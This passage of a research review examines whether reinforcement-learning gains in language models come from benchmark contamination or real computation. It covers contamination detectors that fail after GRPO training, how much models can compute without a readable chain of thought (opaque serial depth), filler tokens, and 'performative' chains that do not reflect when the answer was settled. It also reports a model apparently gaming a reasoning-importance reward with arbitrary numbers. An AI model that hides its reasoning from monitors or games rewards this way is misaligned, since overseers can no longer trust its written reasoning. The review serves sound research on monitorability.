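Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than from Qwen's general strength in mathematics. The arithmetic results fit this view but don't establish it, because the two tests differ in more than their age. A model probably has less to gain from a better format or a switch to code on a long decimal calculation than on a MATH-500 problem.

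### Looking for recall inside the network

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, tried to find the recall itself by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training on wrong-answer rewards. They began with perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises a model. For an answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T after a prompt X, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ | X, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

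Perplexity is 1 when a model is certain of every token and 4 when it gives each token a probability of a quarter. During training, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell while the perplexity of the full text rose. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that the model was getting worse at modelling the problems but quicker to produce their answers. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, answer perplexity stayed high.

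Recall would produce this pattern, but learning the expected form of an answer might too. The comparison with LiveMathBench doesn't show which explanation is right, because the trained model solves only 21% of those problems and so is unlikely to predict their correct answers either way.

Yan and colleagues then used path patching, in which researchers run two versions of a network on the same question, copy one component's activations from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes. They copied activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time. Copying from the feed-forward blocks, which many researchers regard as a network's store of facts, restored much more of the trained model's accuracy than copying from the attention blocks, which move information between tokens. The effect was strong from the early layers through layer 20 of 28 and dropped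 sharply at layer 21. Llama and OLMo showed no similar effect.

Patching alone doesn't show that the recall begins at layer 18, since patching earlier layers worked about as well. Yan and colleagues chose layers 18 to 20 because other measurements also pointed there. For example, the internal states for supposedly leaked problems and for problems the model had always solved diverged fastest in these layers. They call these layers the "functional anchor", meaning the part that triggers recall. They then disabled parts of each feed-forward block and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. For two of the three parts, the shift was largest at layers 21 and 22. They infer that these layers, which they call the "structural adapters", reshape the network's internal state to use the signal from the anchor. This would also explain why patching fails from layer 21 on, since the base model's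 remaining layers can't process the new format.

To test the anchor, the researchers put the base model's feed-forward weights back into layers 18 to 20 of the trained model. Accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%. Doing the same for layers 21 and 22 lowered it by 6 points. Neither change had much effect on problems the model had always solved.

Finally, they picked ten neurons per layer and scaled those neurons' activations up or down while the model answered. At layer 18, amplifying the neurons raised accuracy on the contaminated sets by 4.4 points and suppressing them lowered it by 3.8, with no consistent effect on LiveMathBench. However, the score used to pick the neurons favours those that promote tokens of the correct answer, so it isn't surprising that amplifying them produces more correct answers. The lack of a consistent effect on LiveMathBench is therefore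 more informative.

### What the word "leaked" covers

All of this depends on how Yan and colleagues decided which problems were leaked. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This criterion assumes much of what they set out to show, because a model that had learned to box its answers or to reason better would also turn wrong answers into right ones.

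In Yan and colleagues' experiment with restored weights, the base model scored 78% on the leaked MATH-500 subset, even though by definition it had failed every leaked problem. They attribute this to contamination that predated training. But the score also suggests that the model could already solve many of these problems and had missed them the first time because of the prompt, the format or bad luck.

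Accuracy on LiveMathBench also improved a little, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and abilities the model already had, since they consider the benchmark free of leakage. Some of the MATH-500 gains could have the same cause, and the wrong-then-right rule can't separate those from gains due to memorised answers. Yan and colleagues also treat Minerva as contaminated, although Wu and colleagues found that Qwen could complete almost none of its problems. In Yan and colleagues' tests, completion of the Minerva problems that turned from wrong to right rose after training, so the two studies disagree about this benchmark.

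A more selective experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the gain depends on the neurons the researchers found. They used a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, to detect signs of leakage at layer 19, and halved the activations of fifty neurons only when it detected such signs. The probe detected them on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 problems whose answers had changed from wrong to right, and the intervention made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again. The probe detected no signs of leakage on the 2025 AIME or LiveMathBench.

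This is decent evidence that some of the new answers rely on something specific to older problems. But 109 of the 128 remained after the intervention. The model may recall some of those through other parts of the network and work out others. So the roughly 15% that the intervention removed is not an estimate of how many answers the model had memorised.

### Beyond Qwen2.5

The evidence is less consistent in other models. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, restoring the base weights in layers 18 to 20 cut accuracy on 38 leaked problems from 39.5% to 2.6%. The newer Qwen3-8B can also complete MATH-500 problems from partial prompts, but training on wrong answers changed this ability less. Path patching showed no peak in its middle layers, a result closer to those for Llama and OLMo, but other measurements resembled those for Qwen2.5, with the largest structural shift at layer 33. Yan and colleagues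 describe their results across model sizes as evidence about one family and do not claim that the mechanism is universal.

Random rewards, however, can help models outside the Qwen family. Chen and colleagues used them to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned from R1's chains of thought. Without clipping, its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training became unstable and performance collapsed. It also improved with clipping. They conclude that contamination doesn't account for the gains, but they describe the Llama base model and R1 as contaminated on MATH-500. Their better evidence is that a small Qwen model, which may also be contaminated, did not improve in the same way.

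Chen and colleagues' explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a strong model. If c of G attempts are correct, the correct attempts together lose an average of c(G − c)/G in credit compared with what an accurate verifier would give them. With 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. However, it is also 1.75 when only 2 are correct, so the formula alone doesn't show that strong models are harmed less. Chen and colleagues add that strong models have fewer wrong attempts rewarded. This may explain why training doesn't damage them much, but it doesn't explain why they would improve.

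*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a purely memory-based account. Mao, Yu and colleagues applied random rewards to versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its original training, then tested them on freshly generated arithmetic word problems. At the end of the main training phase, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 points, from 2.5%. Shortly into the next phase, which uses more carefully selected and task-focused text, they raised it by 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

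The effect varied widely across twelve versions from this later phase, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 in only three. Still, models cannot have memorised answers to problems that did not yet exist, so leakage isn't necessary for random rewards to work. This also weakens Wu and colleagues' argument that gains from general ability should have appeared on their clean arithmetic, because whether such gains appear seems to depend on the model, the task and the run.

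In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, no run went above 23%. A model can't learn mathematics from random tokens and random rewards, so it was probably learning to use its existing knowledge more reliably. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the change could be superficial, such as a better way of generating answers.

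*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, lists clipping, contamination and model strength as competing explanations but leaves the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts, settings and models. The explanations also overlap, because the existing tendencies that random rewards strengthen, by whatever mechanism, can include both recalling leaked answers and writing code. Ordinary RLVR rewards correct answers, so none of these experiments shows how often it strengthens recall.

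### Contamination that detectors miss

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to settle the matter by checking each model for contamination. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by including half the questions from six benchmarks in the fine-tuning data, with solutions from a stronger reasoning model. They then tested whether ten detection methods could tell these questions from the other half.

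They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen seen question above an unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. For the Qwen model, the best method scored 89%, and a simple one based on the probability the model assigns to its own responses scored 75%. After a short run of GRPO on clean problems, these scores fell to 80% and 61%. With more GRPO, the simple method did about as well as guessing.

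After GRPO, the contaminated models still benefited from having seen the questions. The Qwen model averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for one trained on clean data throughout. For Llama, the figures were 41.7% and 35.4%. But GRPO had made the models about equally confident on seen and unseen questions, which removes the difference that many detectors rely on. Clipping seems to be the main cause, as the simple method's score fell by only 2 points when Wang and colleagues left clipping out, compared with 14 when they kept it.

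Contamination at the end of training was even harder to detect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned finished reasoning models on benchmark questions with full chains of thought, most detectors did little better than guessing. The average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1 rose from 48% to 60%. The models also became more confident on similar questions they weren't trained on, which suggests they learned something more general than the individual answers.

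These models saw the questions during fine-tuning, often with complete solutions, which may leave different traces than seeing them by chance in pretraining. But the results cover both Qwen and Llama, so the detectors' weakness is not limited to one family. Wu and colleagues could test Qwen's base models directly because Alibaba publishes them. If a developer releases only the finished reasoning model, a negative result from a detector is weak evidence that the model never saw the benchmark.

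## What models can work out without written steps

Even when nobody can search a model's training data, researchers can remove its chain of thought and see which problems it still solves. A correct answer shows that the model did not need the chain for that problem, but not that it recalled the answer, since it may have computed it in its activations.

### What fits into one forward pass

Suppose five cards lie in a row, ABCDE, and someone swaps positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5. The row becomes BACDE, then BCADE, then ECADB. The order matters, since making the same swaps in reverse gives CEBDA. A model that writes down the row after every swap only has to apply one swap at a time, however many there are, while a model that must answer without writing anything down has to work through all the swaps in a fixed number of layers.

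The model could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, instead of applying them one by one, so 128 swaps would take seven rounds. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers. Turns of a dial are easier, because the model can add them up in any order.

Much of the general theory builds on work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who proved that a circuit of fixed depth can compute anything that a single pass of a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) showed how written steps extend what a transformer can compute. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the tokens can record the state and memory of a computation while each pass carries out its next step, so a transformer with an unlimited chain of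 written steps can simulate any computer program. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input length still doesn't let a transformer compute more than fixed-depth circuits can. Widening the network would probably help only if the width grew impractically fast.

*Ceiling of a Task* tested the limit with a version of the card problem. Each input token specified a rearrangement of five objects, and the model had to name the final order out of 60 possibilities. Small transformers that wrote down every intermediate order got all lists right, up to 128 rearrangements. Models trained to answer without a chain could follow only about the first 8 rearrangements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. The researchers also trained models to write chains, then rewarded correct answers using GRPO or one of two other reinforcement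 learning methods. Replacing these models' chains with irrelevant text reduced their accuracy from 71–80% to under 2%, which is chance.

Depth does not explain every failure, though. Without a written chain, Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters scored at most 3% on the same problem stated in words, even with only four moves. They did just as badly on a version where the order of the moves didn't matter. Dozens of layers should be enough for four moves, so these models had probably never learned to work through them internally.

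The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so they can't be used to work out how much a particular model can do. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) offer a measure for actual models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count the longest run of simple operations, such as additions, each on at most two numbers, between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bound ranges from 4,490 operations in the smallest they examined to 11,662 in the largest. One step of reasoning may take a great many of these operations.

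Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer, using slightly different rules for counting:

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ text length⌉ + 17)

With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width adds less than 5% to the depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Redwood Research found that open models have barely become deeper in recent years and that none has a depth above 17,000. Designs that feed activations back into the network instead of written tokens would increase the depth sharply, because every unwritten step adds the depth of another full pass.

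### Keeping the model from writing

The no-chain baseline is easy to get wrong because a model that is supposed to answer directly may still reason in writing. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, looked at 20 published comparisons of answers with and without a chain and found that nothing prevented this in 16 of them.

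Many models answer at length even when told to give only the final answer. Ariel and colleagues gave 29 open models this instruction and told them to show no working under any circumstances, but the models still answered at length a third of the time on school arithmetic. Not all of this text was reasoning. In a sample of long answers collected with a milder instruction, 63% of those on school arithmetic and 68% of those on MATH-500 contained a step towards the answer that the question did not state.

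The team compared these requested answers with forced ones, for which they wrote the opening of the answer and let the model add at most 16 tokens. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 percentage points higher on MATH-500 with a chain of thought than with requested answers, and 16.0 points higher than with forced ones. The first figure understates how much written steps helped, because the model had given long answers to 79% of the questions when answers were only requested. If long answers score like answers with a chain and short ones like forced answers, only 21% of the 16.0-point gain should remain, or about 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7.

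Forced answers are the better baseline for measuring what a model can do without written steps. They may still underestimate it, because reasoning models have had little training in answering this way.

### Three minutes of human work

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their colleagues measured how models' ability to solve tasks without written steps has changed over time. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. They used prompts and output restrictions to keep the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

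For each question, the team estimated how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some benchmarks already had measured times, the team ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. The team then fitted a curve to each model's success rate against human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%, and for GPT-5.5 it was about three minutes. Time horizons have doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 167 to 691 days.

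As a second measure, Ward and colleagues used the fewest reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question in eight attempts. Without written steps, GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens. By this measure, the doubling time was 437 days. Both trends are slower than the 182-day doubling time that an earlier study found for software tasks with chain-of-thought reasoning. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to written reasoning, which they credit with most of the progress since GPT-4.

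Some of the benchmarks include factual recall questions, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their horizon is an imperfect measure of reasoning. A model can recall an answer with very little computation, even if a person would need several minutes to work it out. The trend was similar across subject areas, with doubling times from 246 to 387 days, but this does not rule out memorisation, which could also have grown in all of them.

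Solving a task that takes a person three minutes doesn't mean a model performs three minutes' worth of consecutive steps. The time horizon for work without written steps has doubled every year since 2019, which is about a hundredfold increase. Redwood Research would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep as the deepest open one, so extra depth probably explains little of this increase. It is more likely that models know more facts, have better internal methods or do more work in parallel, but the horizon can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

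### Meaningless tokens that help

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt gave models a problem followed by filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, and required them to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, the filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51%. Strings of dots, nonsense Latin, and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. On generated arithmetic expressions, filler numbers from 1 to 100 raised accuracy from 47% to 59%.

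The filler is the same for every problem, so its wording cannot carry partial results. But each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute, and later positions can read the results through attention. In an expression like (77 + 56) − (35 × 23), the network could work on each bracket at a different position. *Ceiling of a Task* describes this as adding width but not depth. On the rearrangement problem, where each step needs the result of the one before, the filler did not improve performance.

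The benefit depends on the model. Greenblatt first saw it in Claude 3 Opus and found no measurable gain on arithmetic in GPT-4, GPT-4o or DeepSeek V3. With Gemini 3 Pro, filler cut accuracy on arithmetic from 53% to 32%, while repeating the problem raised it to 68%. The problem sets contain a lot of arithmetic, so Greenblatt could not tell whether the extra tokens help with anything else.

Greenblatt's search for suitable problems also turned up evidence of recall. On older sets, including past AIME exams, Opus 4.5 got 80–90% right without written steps, and it did no worse on hard problems than on easy ones. A model that was working out the answers would do worse on the hard ones, so Greenblatt took this as strong evidence of contamination. On the 907 problems he used instead, accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty rose. For instance, Opus 4.5 could count the ways to handcuff an octopus's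 eight tentacles in pairs, but not the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

### Parallel routes to an answer

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, study what happens inside a forward pass by replacing parts of the network with a substitute made of features that are easier to interpret. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. On its own, their best substitute for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases. They therefore add correction terms for the prompt under study and check the graph by changing features in the real model. The graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why the network moved information from one token to another.

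With this method, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one for the rough total and one for the last digit, 5. Neither path is enough by itself, but together they give 95 as long as the rough total is off by less than five, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

The two paths can run in parallel, which suits a network with far more width than depth. The school method is more serial because each column may depend on a carry from the previous one. In 77778 + 22222, the carry runs through all five columns.

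Other graphs show one unwritten result leading to the next. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a prompt about a pregnant patient with abdominal pain, headache and nausea. Although preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, appeared nowhere in the text, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for it alongside features for rival diagnoses. The preeclampsia features then activated features for symptoms that would confirm it, and the most likely completion was "visual disturbances".

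A model can run out of layers before it completes such an internal chain. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes questions that require two facts, such as finding a person's employer and then the employer's home city. Models often fail because they identify the linking fact, here the employer, when few layers remain to use it. Copying the late result back into an earlier layer corrected many of these errors.

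The survey also covers shortcuts that skip the linking fact, like the direct connection from Dallas to Austin. In one study, models formed an internal representation of the linking fact when they reasoned through it, but not when they took the shortcut. Their performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed the shortcuts.

### Is a bag of heuristics a shortcut?

Arithmetic is harder to classify. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama 3 8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They identified the neurons that mattered by replacing individual activations with those from a different problem. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

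Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One fired when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others fired when the first number was even or when an operand fell within a certain range. Each neuron made the answers that fit its pattern slightly more likely, and these small increases added up to make the correct answer, 158, the most likely. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into such types and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

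They tested this by switching neurons off. Removing all the neurons for one type of heuristic lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the 25 neurons in each layer that best matched each problem brought accuracy close to zero, both early and late in training. On problems the model got wrong, the heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less total support, even though more of them matched the problem on average.

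Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. Their conclusion about memorisation is hard to dispute. About half a million sums of two whole numbers have a total of at most 1,000, but only 3,200 neurons are important for addition, so the neurons can't be a table with one entry per sum.

The first half is more contested. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by combining the two numbers' helices. This resembles the circles that Goodfire found in Llama's calculations with months. Nikankin and colleagues think such findings describe only part of the mechanism. The accounts may also describe the same thing at different scales. A neuron that responds to every fifth number looks like a crude rule when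 studied alone, but a method based on remainders would need such neurons.

A shortcut, as defined here, skips the required work and fails when a surface feature or memorised item it relies on is missing. A bag of heuristics that works for nearly every pair of numbers in its range doesn't fit this definition well, because it depends on the numbers' values and doesn't require familiarity with any particular sum. It seems fairer to call it shallow, parallel computation that lacks an algorithm's guarantee of being right. The transformer architecture doesn't rule out a better method. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a transformer trained to add six-digit numbers accurately, whose method the researchers could reverse-engineer.

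### Changing one number

Researchers who can't trace a model's circuit can instead change the question to test whether the model recalls the answer or computes it internally. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, used 250 school arithmetic problems in 11 languages and three Qwen models distilled from R1. They selected the problems that a model got right without written steps in at least one of ten attempts, then changed one number in each so that the correct answer changed too. A model that recalls the answer should still give the old one.

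Without a chain of thought, at least one of ten attempts gave the original problem's answer for about 30% of the edited problems in most languages. The figures were 27–32% in English and 37–52% in Swahili. When the models could write a chain of thought, the English figures fell to 16–25%.

Liu and colleagues treat the 30% as an upper limit on memorisation because about a tenth of the edits accidentally left the answer unchanged. Counting a match in any of ten attempts also inflates the figure, since a wrong calculation can produce the old answer by chance. The rate with a written chain of thought roughly indicates the size of these effects, although recall may also contribute to it.

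The models may not have computed the other 70%, because the test only records whether a model repeats the old answer. A random wrong answer counts the same as a correct recalculation. Liu and colleagues' other test partly addresses this by rewording the problem while keeping its meaning. Without a chain, the models still solved 70–86% of the reworded English problems within ten attempts. They couldn't have done this by simply matching the exact wording, but they could have recognised a familiar problem in new words and recalled its answer.

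There is therefore good evidence that the models compute some answers to easy problems internally, but this test can't measure how many. On translated AIME problems, the same models rarely produced the correct answer before they had written it somewhere in the chain, so there were few early correct answers to explain.

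## When the answer is settled during the chain of thought

To find out when a model arrives at its answer, researchers cut its chain of thought at many points and check what it would answer at each. Removing the chain entirely doesn't show this.

### Forced answering

In forced answering, the model first writes a full chain of thought and a final answer. The researchers then cut the chain after its first few sentences, add the marker that normally ends it, and write the opening of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model has to finish that line immediately. The researchers record the answer, or the probability the model gives to each possible answer, then repeat with the cut one sentence later. Cutting before the first sentence gives the no-chain baseline.

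Suppose a model's forced answers to a multiple-choice question at seven successive cuts are A, D, B, B, D, D, D. The correct answer is D, which is also the model's final answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, treat the answer as settled from its last change, which is at the fifth cut. *Drop the Act* (2026), which proposes a way to train models not to write unnecessary steps, uses the first cut at which the forced answer is correct. Here that is the second cut, even though the model then switches to B. This definition lets one lucky guess make all the later steps count as unnecessary. When counting from the last change, one stray answer near the end makes the decision look late, so Datta and colleagues also report results that ignore changes lasting only a few sentences.

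In one study, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of cases and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. That share depends heavily on the mix of tasks. The model's answer almost never changed when it had to choose a software tool, but changed about three-quarters of the time on maths problems. On three harder tests, including the 2026 AIME, models still wrote between 32% and 67% of their reasoning tokens after the last change.

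Results in forecasting are similar. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a model's forced answer matched the one it usually gave after free reasoning on 67% of questions. The chain mostly made the model more confident in the candidate it already favoured. Free reasoning did only 1.9 percentage points better than forced answering.

### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn forced answering into a score for a whole chain, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Let pₖ be the probability of the model's answer when the model has only the first k of the chain's T tokens, and p_T the probability after the full chain. CIR is the average distance between the two:

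CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has just two outcomes, this answer or any other. If m is the midpoint (p + q)/2, then

JS(p, q) = ½ · D(p, m) + ½ · D(q, m)

D(p, m) = p · ln(p/m) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

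Suppose a chain has four cut points, the last of which is the full chain. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 at every cut, all four divergences are 0 and so is the CIR, because the model was just as sure before it had written most of the chain. If the probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.9, the midpoint for each of the first three cuts is 0.575. The two D terms are about 0.218 and 0.259, so each of these divergences is about 0.238. The divergence at the last cut is 0, so the CIR is 3 × 0.238 / 4, or about 0.18.

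The score also depends on how early the answer becomes likely. If the probability had jumped to 0.9 at the second cut and stayed there, the CIR would be only about 0.06, even though the chain would have raised the probability by the same amount. A chain that solves the problem quickly and then spends a long time checking can therefore have a low CIR.

Yu and colleagues also measure whether someone could work out the answer from the chain alone, which they call the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). They delete the answer from the chain and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the steps and report the result, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results match and 0 otherwise.

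They describe SR as a lenient measure because a chain can pass with steps missing. But it seems strict in one respect, since a chain that states the right method without repeating the numbers from the question would fail. For example, "Transpose the matrix, then reverse each row" is a correct way to rotate a matrix by 90 degrees, but nobody can apply it without seeing the matrix.

### What RLVR does to the scores

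Yu and colleagues used these scores to test whether RLVR makes models rely on their chains of thought. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-tuned model that had not been through RLVR, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17, and by the end CIR was below 0.1 on 18 of the 40 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points, and scores that started low tended to stay low.

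The chains on low-scoring tasks often shrank to a vague plan or a restatement of the rules. The most extreme case came from another model, Llama 3.2 3B, on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the cells. Its whole chain became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt's example of the required layout.

If these chains contributed nothing, the models should have been able to learn the tasks without them. Yu and colleagues trained new copies of Qwen2.5-3B to answer immediately. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the copies without a chain were on average 5 points more accurate than those with one. On the remaining tasks, the models with a chain were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is better evidence than CIR alone. A chain that solved the problem early and then checked the answer would also have a low CIR, but a model trained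 without a chain would probably do worse.

These were small models limited to 1,024 tokens per chain, and many of the puzzles may have been easy enough to learn without writing anything. Results differed on harder problems. When Yu and colleagues trained on the most difficult level of the MATH competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

A model can score higher and still reason incorrectly. One published chain from the trained model calculates the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. The region is a square with an area of 4.5, but the chain describes it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. The derivation is wrong, even though a reader can follow its steps to the correct answer and the model's answer may well depend on them.

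### Two remedies

The chains may be vague because the starting model rarely writes useful steps for these puzzles, so RLVR has little to reinforce. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with scores near zero, including small sudokus and matrix rotation. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student, fine-tuned the starting model on the steps but not the final answers, and then ran RLVR as before.

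Even two or eight examples helped. Without any, CIR ended at about 0.05 and SR below 0.1. With two or eight, CIR ended between about 0.18 and 0.28 and SR between 0.45 and 0.5. With 64 or 512, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR 0.65 to 0.75. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. A chain of thought could therefore help on these puzzles, but with no examples, the model learned to answer without useful steps.

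In the other remedy, which needs no examples from a stronger model, Yu and colleagues added either the SR or the CIR of each attempt to its reward for a correct answer. They estimated CIR from ten cut points to save computation. Rewarding one score generally raised the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same. To check that the models hadn't learned to raise SR by copying the question into the chain, they removed restatements of the question and measured again, and the improvement remained. On tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded, the added reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, since it gives no information about how to solve the problem.

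An obvious weakness of rewarding CIR is that a model can earn the reward by keeping the answer unpredictable until the end. One of the printed chains appears to do this. The puzzle is to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. The model trained with the CIR reward names a standard method, writes two lists of about twenty seemingly arbitrary numbers, and finishes with "The answer is: 557". Such a chain would score well if nothing earlier made 557 likely.

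### Performative reasoning

Yu and colleagues studied models at the start of RLVR. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked at two large finished reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They call reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. To detect this, they compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished chain:

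- **A probe** reads the model's activations up to that point.
- **Forced answering** makes the model choose an option immediately.
- **A text reader**, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sees only the written words and says which option the model seems to have settled on, if any.

The team trained the probe to predict the model's own final choice, whether or not it was correct. An ordinary probe that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance, so they used one that learns how much weight to give each token written so far. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it predicted R1's choice with 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions. The same kind of probe trained on random labels was 28% accurate, about the same as guessing, so the 88% didn't come from the probe solving the questions itself.

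The questions came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the beginning, long before the reader could tell what the model would choose. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved more gradually.

Boppana and colleagues express this as a performativity rate. They plot each method's accuracy against position in the chain, then take the average difference between the reader's slope and that of the probe or forced answers. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over the chain while the reader's rises from 35% to 95%. With position measured from 0 to 1, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.6, and the rate is 0.5.

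| Model and benchmark | Probe and reader | Forced answers and reader |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's rate of 0.417 doesn't mean that 42% of its chains or tokens are performative. A model can also have an early answer and still have a rate near 0, because the two curves can rise in parallel with a constant gap between them. At the start of R1's chains on GPQA-Diamond, at least one of the probe and the forced answer already matched the final choice on about 60% of questions. Two independent random guesses would include the final choice on 44%.

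The reader also had instructions to predict an answer only when the text clearly pointed to one, which delays its predictions. But the instructions were the same on both benchmarks, so they are unlikely to explain why R1's rates differ so much between them.

Boppana and colleagues found that the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end in 215 of R1's 522 chains on MMLU. In one, about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe favoured option B from the first step, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Passages where R1 reconsidered or corrected itself were less than half as frequent in these 215 chains as in the others (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045). Boppana and colleagues conclude that such passages usually reflect real uncertainty. That seems right as a general tendency, but they found no consistent relationship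 between when a model wrote that it was reconsidering and when the probe's prediction shifted.

### What a probe can pick up

A probe may succeed even if the model hasn't decided on an answer. A chain of thought that weighs several options names them, and just before it names one, the activations must contain the information needed to write that name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether probes might be detecting this information rather than a decision.

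They gave Qwen3.5-4B made-up logic puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the token just before the chain first named a wrong candidate, using only cases where the correct one had not yet appeared. A probe trained to predict the candidate about to be named was right 97% of the time, against a baseline of 23%. A probe trained to predict the final answer was right only 22% of the time, against a baseline of 19%. Near the end of the chain, a probe identified the final answer in 18% of cases sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and in 86% one token before.

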